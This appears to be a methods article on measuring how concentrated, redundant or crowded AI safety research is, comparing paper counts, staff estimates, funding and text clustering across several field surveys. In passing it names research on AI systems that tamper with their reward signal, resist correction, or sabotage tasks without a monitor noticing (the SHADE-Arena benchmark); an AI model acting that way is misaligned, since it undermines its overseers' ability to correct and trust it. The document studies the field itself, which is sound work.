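# Measuring topic concentration and redundancy in AI safety research

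## What crowding in a research field means and how it could be measured

AI safety research is the branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. The field has no sharp boundary, but the definitions collected in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) mostly concern preventing harm. The paper sorts the work into non-empirical research on such harms, empirical research on understanding current systems, and empirical research on preventing or reducing the harm they do. Familiar topics include interpretability (working out what a trained model computes internally), alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its failures) and evaluations (testing what a model can do or tends to do). In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 34 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a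 rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers.

The best topic for anyone funding AI safety research or hoping to join the field depends partly on what everyone else is doing. Gavin opened the 2023 *Shallow Review*, an index of the research agendas then active, by pointing out that nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. Funders seem to agree. Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, paid for the 2025 edition, a project of Arb Research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's goal as progress on the "most important and neglected problems", and judging whether a problem is neglected requires some idea of who works on it. In its introduction to a review of the field that it commissioned from Michael Dickens, the think tank Rethink Priorities called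 for repeated scans of where funding and talent are concentrated and where the next dollar or full-time worker would reduce risk most. For people choosing a project, *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) proposes a live database of how many people work on each intervention, because its author looked for one and found none.

### Concentration, redundancy, crowding and herding

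The complaint that a field has become "crowded" can mean several things, and they do not go together as reliably as one might expect.

Concentration is the degree to which a field's papers or researchers fall into a few topics. Redundancy is the degree to which a paper adds nothing to what other papers already establish. A field can be very concentrated without being redundant at all. For example, 80 of a field's 100 papers might address one topic, with the other 20 spread over nine more. If each of the 80 solves a different part of the main topic's problem, each adds a result that the other papers lack.

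Suppose another field has 100 papers, spread evenly over ten topics, and the ten papers on each topic are near-copies, with the same question, method and answer. Measured by the number of papers per topic, this field is as diverse as a field with ten topics can be. But someone who read one paper from each topic would learn nearly everything that all 100 contain.

(Next to nothing, because repetition has some value. A second team that runs the same experiment and gets the same answer gives people more reason to trust the first team. Two papers can look alike and still both be worth having. The tenth repetition is harder to defend.)

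A topic is crowded when one more paper on it is worth less because so many other researchers work on it. Crowding is about the value of the next paper, whereas concentration and redundancy describe existing papers. Whether the 80-paper topic is crowded therefore depends on how much of its problem is left to solve. If the problem has a thousand separate parts of equal importance, the 81st paper is worth as much as the first. If it has only 81 parts, everyone still on the topic is competing for the last one. A very small topic can also be crowded, as when five teams race to answer a question that needs answering only once. Crowding can also occur without redundancy. If researchers solve the most valuable parts of a problem first, later papers may be entirely new and still matter less.

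Herding and healthy consolidation differ in why researchers chose their topics. Researchers herd when they choose a topic because others chose it, overriding their own evidence about its merit. Consolidation is healthy when researchers concentrate on a topic or method because evidence shows it to be better than the alternatives. Either could have produced the 80 papers on one topic. Each author might have run small pilot studies on several topics and found the same one most promising. Or only the first few authors might have found it most promising, and later authors followed them despite pilot results that favoured other topics; economists have models of how a few early choices can set off such a chain. Because both histories could end in the same 80 papers, distinguishing them requires knowing what evidence the authors had when they chose, which paper counts don't show.

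The definition of herding is also narrower than the everyday use of the word. A newcomer who follows more experienced colleagues is not herding in this sense if she has no evidence of her own to override. Researchers who do herd can still end up on the right topic by luck.

### The four steps of a measurement

To measure how a field spreads its effort, a researcher has to choose a corpus (the set of papers to count), sort it into topics, compute an index from the sizes of the topics, and compare the index with a standard for what it should be. Silva's study, whose main purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, illustrates all four steps and shows where the difficulty lies.

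The corpus began with 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,182 papers as safety research. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition, restricted to highly capable systems, and called definitions the study's main design decision. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* shows how much that decision can affect the count. Using a very broad definition and a far wider pool of publications, it found about 45,000 safety-related articles for 2018 to 2023.

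Silva's taxonomy sorts the safety papers into a fixed list of 19 topics. The share of papers in the three largest topics is about the simplest index of concentration available. Those topics, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, together hold 72% of the papers. The taxonomy also combines the 19 topics into seven broader groups, and the three largest groups hold 79% of the same papers.

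Most measurements don't address whether 72% is too much, and without a way to decide that, an index can't be used to judge whether a field is too concentrated. Silva attempts an answer. Control (keeping a possibly hostile model from doing damage), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, which Silva finds very low for a field whose public case rests on catastrophic risk. The comparison is fair but limited, because nobody can derive from that public case how many papers on biological risk there ought to be, and researchers may have good reasons not to publish some of that work. Counting papers by main topic can also obscure their purpose. Some interpretability researchers hope to catch deceptive models, but their papers are still counted under interpretability.

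A proper standard would have to account for the value of papers on each topic. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* papers on a topic have a total value of *w* × ln(*n*), where *w* is the topic's importance. One more paper is then worth roughly *w*/*n*, which shrinks as the topic fills up. This is the simplest form of crowding. The best way to divide 100 papers is to make *w*/*n* equal across all topics, since otherwise moving a paper from a topic with a lower *w*/*n* to one with a higher *w*/*n* would add value. Each topic should therefore receive papers in proportion to its importance. If one topic matters 36 times as much as each of nine others, it should get 80 papers and the others about two each, which is how the lopsided field described above is divided. If all ten topics matter equally, each should get ten, and the same field is badly out of balance even though its index is unchanged.

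The importance of a topic is a matter of judgement, and the available judgements were not made to measure crowding. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, comes closest. It asked respondents to score research areas for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two scores into a measure of promise with a maximum of 25. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years of conferences, which may suggest a shortage but does not establish one.

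The scores out of 25 rank the areas, but they don't show how many papers each area should have. The formula also has no term for how many people already work in an area, which is central to crowding. The survey found eight areas that experts rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The scores alone can't determine whether such an area should receive very little effort or much more than $10 million.

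Funders' wish lists come closer to showing whether one more project would be worthwhile. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), a guide for grant applicants, describes 21 research areas and marks the funder's favourites with a star and those where applicants face a high bar with a dagger. These marks are one funder's opinion, and a dagger could reflect doubts about a topic's merit as easily as a belief that enough people work on it.

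Some analysts fall back on comparing the field with an even spread across topics, or with its own past. An even spread is the right target only if all topics matter equally, and hardly anyone believes they do. A comparison with the past can show that a field has narrowed, but not whether it has narrowed too far. Informal judgments also lack a standard for how much is too much. Gavin guessed in 2023, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's computations) "probably has its share of people by now". Gavin may well have been right, but did not say what the proper share would be.

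### Papers, researchers, money and citations

Crowding can also be measured by counting researchers, money or citations instead of papers, and the choice can greatly change how crowded a topic appears. Dangerous-capability evaluations, for example, make up 0.5% of Silva's safety papers, or about 5% if one adds evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and third-party audits. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which attempts to count the people in the field, lists 645 full-time equivalents at technical safety organisations, of whom 100 (about 16%) work at three evaluation groups (METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute). According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2024 by the time of the analysis.

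These figures come from different years and are based on different definitions of an evaluation, so the exact ratios mean little. But there are also good reasons to expect the counts to differ.

Counting papers misses work that researchers don't write up and, in Silva's case, work that a conference doesn't accept. Evaluation groups, for example, often publish reports on their own websites instead. Papers also take very different amounts of effort, so a topic where a student can finish a project in three months will produce more papers than one that needs a team and two years.

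Counting researchers avoids that problem but introduces others. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 people it lists at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 30 at Google DeepMind as "misc". It also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. A reader who works on technical safety at a university raised a more basic objection, and the author agreed, that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations and misses the many who do safety research elsewhere.

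Funding shifts earlier than either. The 68% figure is already out of date, and it was only approximate, since the analyst sorted most grants by name alone and admitted to errors. Coefficient Giving has since reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A single grant can now substantially change how funding is distributed across topics. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding for a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is nearly six times the $28 million behind the 68% figure, and the organisation was still recruiting when it received the grant, so any papers will come later. This fits *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset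 of 18 research directions since 2005, in which money and research attention rarely align and one tends to follow the other by years.

Funding is also hard to track. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the Resolution grant does not appear in Coefficient Giving's public database, and no grant database covers what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Citations measure how much attention papers receive, which can differ from how many papers there are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, dividing credit for each paper among institutions according to authorship. Across all research on generative AI, the universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, while the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic,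 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind also had more papers. The companies' lead came mainly from work on alignment and testing, so a map of topics weighted by citations would give those two more prominence.

A citation-based map would also be sensitive to missing papers, because a few papers receive so many of the citations. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. They count 17,709 citations for OpenAI in total, so including that paper could have raised the total by more than 70%.

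Measuring redundancy requires comparing what papers establish. Researcher numbers and funding are better measures of crowding than paper counts, because they reflect the current effort on a topic, including work that nobody has written up yet. Most maps of AI safety research still count papers or published agendas because these are public.

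## Choosing the papers and sorting them by topic

AI safety has no journal of its own and no category in the main repositories of research papers, so ETO had to write its own definition and asks readers to treat its counts as estimates. Besides changing the total, a selection method that misses some topics more often than others will make the field look more or less concentrated than it is.

### Keyword searches

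Searching for keywords is the easiest way to build a corpus. A search's precision is the share of returned papers that are about AI safety, and its recall is the share of all AI safety papers that it finds. Researchers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the results. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on papers that the search didn't return.

For *AI safety*, an early quantitative study of the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) adjusted their queries to Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They searched separately for eleven areas, from value alignment to privacy, and gave up on others, such as verifiability, because every query returned too many irrelevant results. Searches like these can miss a topic whose researchers share no distinctive vocabulary, however much work it attracts. Juric and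 colleagues also warned that a good deal of interesting work appeared only as preprints, blog posts and comments, which made people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas. If they were right, database searches tend to miss the work in which redundancy is most common.

Requiring peer review narrows the corpus further. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and a similar database, Web of Science. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, from design to deletion. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117, including some preprints, by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts first, then full texts, removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave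 no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research covers far more than existential risk. The largest of their eight types of risk was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as training a classifier on wrongly labelled data. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction.

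Their corpus supports that conclusion, but the search terms probably contributed to it. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy labels. The requirement of a safety motivation must have removed some of these, but noise and outliers still ranked first. The review also leaves out most preprints, company research and forum discussion, as the pair acknowledge, and its search ended in 2023, before most of the field's growth.

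More recent projects use a language model to filter the search results. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand, then had a model judge every paper that matched at least one. It kept 6,442 papers and scored each by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were classed as "pure" safety papers. This rule is strict, since a paper with nine safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.9 and counts as mixed. The language model can raise the precision of the search but can't improve its recall, because it only judges papers that match a keyword.

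ETO trained a classifier to identify safety articles. Staff at CSET, a research centre, first labelled articles by hand. ETO's team then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, tested them against those labels and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. The team used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained the classifier on the rough labels and then ran it on every English-language AI article in the database. Most of the rules ETO describes use keywords, but they also include the year of publication. Using the year may improve accuracy on average, but it could also mean that some of the field's apparent growth comes from the counting method.

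### Lists of known researchers and companies

A corpus can also be built by listing labs and researchers and collecting their work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing set of papers with work from 35 labs and a number of individual researchers, chosen from references in earlier work. The labs range from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to small non-profits such as the Center on Long-Term Risk. This method finds papers whose titles lack the usual keywords, but it misses labs and researchers the compilers have never heard of, and there may be many. When a reader named organisations missing from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, its author replied that they had never come up in the search.

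When companies are themselves the subject, a list of them is the obvious place to start. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, studied what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to find preprints with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. This gave them 80 papers, and they put each one in the single category that fitted it best:

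- enhancing human feedback, 31 papers
- mechanistic interpretability, 19
- robustness, 10
- safety evaluations, 9
- power-seeking tendencies, 3
- honest AI, 3
- safety by design, 2
- unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge), 2
- model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study), 1
- multi-agent safety, 0
- control, 0

Delaney and colleagues could find two categories with no papers only because they drew up their categories from existing research agendas and expert advice, instead of from the 80 papers. A taxonomy built entirely from the papers in a corpus can't reveal a topic with no papers, because every category comes from at least one paper.

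A topic can also show zero papers because the search missed them. It missed DeepMind's *Melting Pot 2.0*, a set of tests relevant to multi-agent safety, because the title contained none of the keywords. It missed other relevant DeepMind papers because their first authors were from outside the company. A bug in the team's code also wrongly excluded some papers from an earlier version of the study, and the team corrected the error in September 2024.

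Unpublished work is a bigger problem, and better code can't fix it. Companies may keep safety research to themselves because it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that these reasons apply more to some topics than others. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, whereas some robustness research would show attackers how to defeat a defence. A map of published company research may therefore overstate interpretability's share and understate that of robustness. To compensate, Delaney and colleagues considered which topics would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. This suggests where unpublished work might be but doesn't measure how much there is.

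How much companies withhold may also change over time. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. A topic could shrink on a map of company papers even as more people worked on it.

### Conference papers: the AI Safety Research Tracker

Collecting every paper a conference accepted avoids having to guess keywords or names. The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026, does this for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. It covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

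A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety (meaning advanced systems and misalignment), reliability and explainability (including truthfulness), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 topics and rated how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale.

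Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The compilers describe this as a roughly 25-fold increase, but that figure is unreliable because the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model had accepted three more from that year, the increase would have been about 19-fold. The rise since 2023, from 101 papers to 999, is much more reliable. Over 90% of all the tracker's safety papers date from 2024 or later.

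The table gives the tracker's full count by topic. It also gives Silva's counts, which cover ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, because Silva's 19 topics include all 17 of the tracker's.

| Topic | Tracker: papers | Tracker: share | Silva: papers | Silva: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
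| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 21 | 1.0% |
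| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | <0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% | 1 | <0.1% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such topic | – | 91 | 4.2% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such topic | – | 13 | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **2,328** | | **2,182** | |

(Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems whose work people can't easily check. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.)

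The two projects agree closely on the share of accepted papers that are safety research. For 2025, the tracker's figure is 6.1% and Silva's is 6.4%. For 2024, the figures are 4.2% and 4.0%, and for 2023 both are 1.5%.

They agree less on what the research is about. Adversarial robustness makes up more than twice as large a share of the tracker as of Silva's count, while red-teaming makes up a much smaller share. Together, the two topics make up 25% of the papers in both. This suggests that the projects found a similar amount of work on attacks and defences but divided it differently. Differences in coverage could also explain some of the disagreement, since 43% of the tracker's papers come from 2026, which Silva leaves out, and Silva includes conferences on language processing and AI ethics.

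As with Silva's broader groups, merging topics makes the same papers look more concentrated. The tracker's three largest topics hold 61% of its papers. Counting red-teaming and adversarial robustness as one topic would raise that figure to 73%.

The tracker excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. Its compilers therefore recommend reading the results as a picture of how safety is entering mainstream AI research, not as a map of the whole field. They also did not try to score how much each paper bears on existential risk, because they found that language models did this badly and that even human judgements could conflict. As a result, a paper can count as safety research even if it is only loosely connected to any realistic danger.

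Conference reviewers also affect the mix of topics. The three conferences accept 20–30% of the papers they receive. If reviewers prefer topics with clear benchmarks and familiar methods, those topics will dominate the accepted papers even if researchers submit a much wider range. The tracker has no data on rejected papers by topic, so it can't separate reviewers' preferences from researchers'.

Its data do show that a corpus built from a list of known safety organisations would now miss most conference papers on safety. The compilers searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations,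 which is too few to change these shares much.

### How far to trust a language model's sorting

Both projects use a language model because sorting tens of thousands of papers by hand would take too long. The tracker's compilers published their instructions to the model and its stated reasoning for every safety paper, so that others can check individual decisions. Silva measured how often a second model agreed with the first.

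Silva sorts the papers in two stages. In the first, the model screens every paper and keeps doubtful ones, because a paper wrongly excluded here can't be recovered later. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second stage, the model rereads each abstract with longer instructions and classifies safety as the paper's main goal, an equal goal or a side note. Dropping the papers where safety was a side note removed nearly a third of the candidates.

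A model from a different developer, Gemma 4, then repeated both stages on samples. Silva reports the result as raw agreement and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. An agreement of 85% with a kappa of 0.46 implies that the models would agree about 72% of the time by chance, which is high because most candidates pass this second test.

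Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is this common, and a statistic less sensitive to this gave 0.79. One of the paper's authors also read 34 of the cases where the models disagreed about this test, and agreed with the main model in 29. That is reassuring, though a check by someone outside the project would have been stronger.

The agreement scores cover whether a paper belongs in the study and how it treats race and social harm, but not the sorting into 19 topics, which any measure of concentration depends on. The two projects treat red-teaming and adversarial robustness differently, which suggests that the sorting may be less reliable than the decision about what counts as safety research.

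### Research agendas: the Shallow Review

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes much of the informal work that conference counts leave out. It sorts papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas, each a line of research shared by several papers or groups. According to the Review's *Methodology* page, the work in an agenda may be linked by similar methods, similar aims or shared leaders. Agendas are therefore very uneven units, ranging from a tightly organised programme at a single company to a loose label for what hundreds of people do without thinking of themselves as a group.

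The team collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much safety research first appears, along with several people's collections of links and a year of Twitter. This produced about 3,300 candidate links, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025, of which they kept about 800. (Another passage on the same page gives 2,000 and 700.) A language model first filtered the links and suggested an agenda for each. Because it made systematic omissions, the team reviewed and reclassified by hand everything that had passed the filter.

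The team left out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and general capability evaluations. They also admit to favouring work that is easy to recognise as research, on problems that people already know how to write papers about. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, twice the time spent per entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), but mostly without specialist knowledge of the subject.

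A paper can appear under several agendas. For example, SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, is listed under both control and Anthropic. This is often more accurate than forcing a paper into one category, but it means there are more entries than distinct papers, and shares calculated from the entries count some papers more than once.

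The team warns on the *Methodology* page that the taxonomy is specific to its year. They redrew it as they wrote, splitting some agendas and merging others, after a language model's attempt to update it from the papers gave poor results. They also tried automatic clustering, which did no better. The 2024 edition first divided the field into controlling AI systems and understanding them, while the 2025 edition first divided it into methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition, put several groups working on evaluations, including ARC Evals, DeepMind and Apollo, into one entry. The 2025 edition has twelve entries on evaluations.

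Changes in the number of agendas between editions mostly reflect how the team chose to divide research into agendas. The number of links is also a poor measure of growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360. Most of the remaining increase presumably came from searching harder, which the team also gives as a reason.

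The Review also contains errors. A reader who works with AE Studio reported that all three papers listed in the company's entry had invented titles, although the links were correct. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a web address that was obviously a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The team had used language models to extract details such as titles and to format the final text. It had reviewed the results closely but evidently missed these errors.

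At least one other entry has a similar problem. Arb Research lists a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) under two agendas, with a different first author each time. Errors like these matter little to someone who clicks on the links, but a program that uses the list to detect repeated work might treat one paper as two or compare titles that don't exist.

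### Where the two maps disagree

Interpretability has a similar share in the tracker and the Review, but the two differ sharply on other topics. It makes up 28% of the tracker's papers, and the Review's section on looking inside models contains about 26% of the outputs listed under agendas.

The clearest case is control, where the tracker has nine papers from eight years of conferences and Arb Research lists 22 outputs for a single year. Many of the 22 would never appear at a conference, since they include blog posts, a software library and a government funding programme. Others might be in the tracker under a different topic, because its model assigns each paper only one, and a paper on monitoring an untrusted model could reasonably go under monitoring, control or scheming. The tracker's data are public, so someone could look up the 22 titles to see how much each explanation contributes.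 Until someone does, the tracker is weak evidence that researchers neglect control, and better evidence that work on control rarely reaches the three conferences under that name.

Agent foundations has a similar gap, with 27 papers in eight years of the tracker and 10 outputs in one year of the Review. Alignment training has the opposite gap. It is the tracker's second-largest topic, with about a fifth of all papers, but its closest equivalent in the Review has a small share of the outputs. Academic researchers submit a lot of this work to conferences, and the Review's team may have considered little of it important enough to list.

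The Review also estimates how many people work on many of its agendas, in full-time equivalents. Ranking the agendas by these estimates gives a very different order from ranking them by number of outputs.

| Agenda | What it involves | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting a model by optimising its outputs | over 500 | 18 |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors around a model in use | 100+ | 6 |
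| Synthetic data | Training models to behave well on AI-generated data | 50–150 | 8 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Unlearning | Removing specific knowledge or abilities from a model | 10–50 | 18 |
| Emergent misalignment | Studying how narrow bad training causes broad bad behaviour | 10–50 | 17 |
| Control | Getting useful work safely from a possibly hostile model | 5–50 | 22 |

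Iterative alignment has at least ten times as many staff as control but slightly fewer outputs. Its count of 18 outputs covers the two entries with "iterative alignment" in their names. Adding the four related entries that follow them raises the count to 43, but control still has at least five times as many outputs per person.

Most of the people in the iterative alignment estimate work on post-training teams at AI companies, where they turn a raw model into a usable product. Much of what they learn is used in the next model but never appears in a paper. The work they do publish may also be undercounted. Arb Research says that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, which can run to 60 pages. A system card may describe dozens of experiments but count as one output, or as none if the corpus contains only conference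 papers.

Staff numbers may be the better guide to crowding, but these estimates are very rough. Many are ranges whose top is five or ten times the bottom. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* gave one agenda a staff of 1–10, and a reader later put the true average for the year at 2. Errors of that size make it impossible to rank control against unlearning or emergent misalignment. Control still has far fewer staff than iterative alignment, since its highest estimate is a tenth of the lowest for iterative alignment.

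## Grouping papers by the similarity of their text

The topic counts so far depend on a list of topics that someone wrote before reading the papers or while sorting them. Clustering works without such a list: a program groups papers with similar text, and someone names the groups afterwards. People still decide how many topics there are by choosing the software settings, but this decision is harder for readers to see.

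### From abstracts to clusters

A typical project starts by turning each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. SPECTER, a language model made for scientific papers, produces 768 numbers per paper. Its developers trained it on citations, moving the embeddings of papers that cite each other closer together and pushing other pairs apart (Liang, van Eck and colleagues, 2025, *Citation importance-aware document representation learning for large-scale science mapping*). A map built with SPECTER therefore partly reflects who tends to cite whom, even though the model receives only titles and abstracts.

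According to Liang and colleagues, models trained on text alone tend to place all scientific papers in a narrow part of the embedding space, which makes it hard to distinguish papers on related subjects.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per paper, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

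Writing style affects embeddings, so papers on different subjects can have similar ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that AI safety papers have moved closer over time to the average embedding of AI ethics papers. It also warned that some of this shift may come from researchers using generative AI, which makes scientific prose more uniform. The same effect could make a field look more concentrated when only its prose has changed.

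Points in hundreds of dimensions tend to be about equally far apart, so dense groups are hard to tell from their surroundings. Many projects therefore reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, usually with a method called UMAP. It links each paper to its nearest neighbours, then arranges all the papers in a space with fewer dimensions so that linked papers stay close. The user chooses how many neighbours to link and how many dimensions the new space has.

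The next step is to cluster the papers. With k-means, the user picks the number of clusters, *k*. The program places *k* centres among the papers, assigns each paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats the last two steps until no paper changes cluster. Every paper is put in a cluster, even a paper that resembles no other in the corpus.

HDBSCAN, the main alternative, groups papers that lie in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned as outliers. It starts with a density requirement so low that all the papers form one group, then raises it gradually. Papers in sparse regions drop out and the group splits. A fragment becomes its own cluster only if it has a minimum number of papers, which the user sets. This produces a tree of clusters within clusters, and another setting determines which branches to keep.

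Finally, the clusters need names. Two common methods are to extract the most characteristic words of each cluster and to have a language model write a title and description from the abstracts. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), a study of 209 papers, used both.

Topic models are an older approach that represents each paper as a mixture of topics. In the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a set of probabilities for words. To calculate the probability of finding a word in a paper, LDA multiplies the word's probability in each topic by that topic's share of the paper, then adds the results. The program searches for the topics and shares that best fit the words in the corpus. A paper on using interpretability to catch deceptive models might be 60% interpretability and 40% deception, so it would add 0.6 of a paper to the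 interpretability total and 0.4 to the deception total.

Mixtures suit papers that belong to several topics, which clustering has to put in one cluster or none. But LDA uses raw word counts, as *Technical Report on classification of literature related to children speech disorder* (2025) points out, so it can miss the connection between papers that describe one idea in different words. (The terminology is confusing here. BERTopic, a popular program, calls its output topics, but it clusters embeddings. With HDBSCAN it assigns each paper to at most one cluster.)

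### Five clusters of alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to AI safety in *Understanding AI alignment research*, before most of the field's growth. They mapped only the two largest sources they collected, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, leaving out blogs, books, newsletters and interview transcripts. They embedded each title and abstract with SPECTER, using the first two to five paragraphs for the many forum posts without an abstract. They then clustered the full embeddings with k-means and used UMAP to draw the map.

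To choose the number of clusters, they calculated how far papers lay from their cluster centres for different values of *k*. This total always falls as *k* rises, so analysts look for the point where another cluster stops helping much. Kirchner and colleagues settled on five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective:

- alignment foundations (the conceptual and formal groundwork), 988 articles
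- value alignment (working out human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them), 670
- tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models), 593
- agent alignment (systems that act in an environment), 567
- AI governance, 383

These add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the paper's table lists for the two sources. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

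The researchers named the clusters by looking at the most prolific authors in each, with word clouds as a check. But the appendix labels the agent alignment cluster "reinforcement learning" and the tool alignment cluster "language modeling". The same groups of papers are compatible with dividing the field by the kind of system to be aligned, as the labels in the main text suggest, or by machine learning technique, as those in the appendix do.

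The clusters may also partly reflect where people publish. Most of the work in the three more theoretical clusters appeared on the Alignment Forum, and most of the work in the other two on arXiv. The opening paragraphs of a forum post rarely read like an abstract, so format alone could account for some of the separation. Kirchner and colleagues offer some evidence that the clusters capture more than that, because different researchers dominate different clusters even though the embeddings contain no authors' names. This evidence is not conclusive, since researchers have recognisable styles and a model trained on citations tends to place papers by people who cite each other close together.

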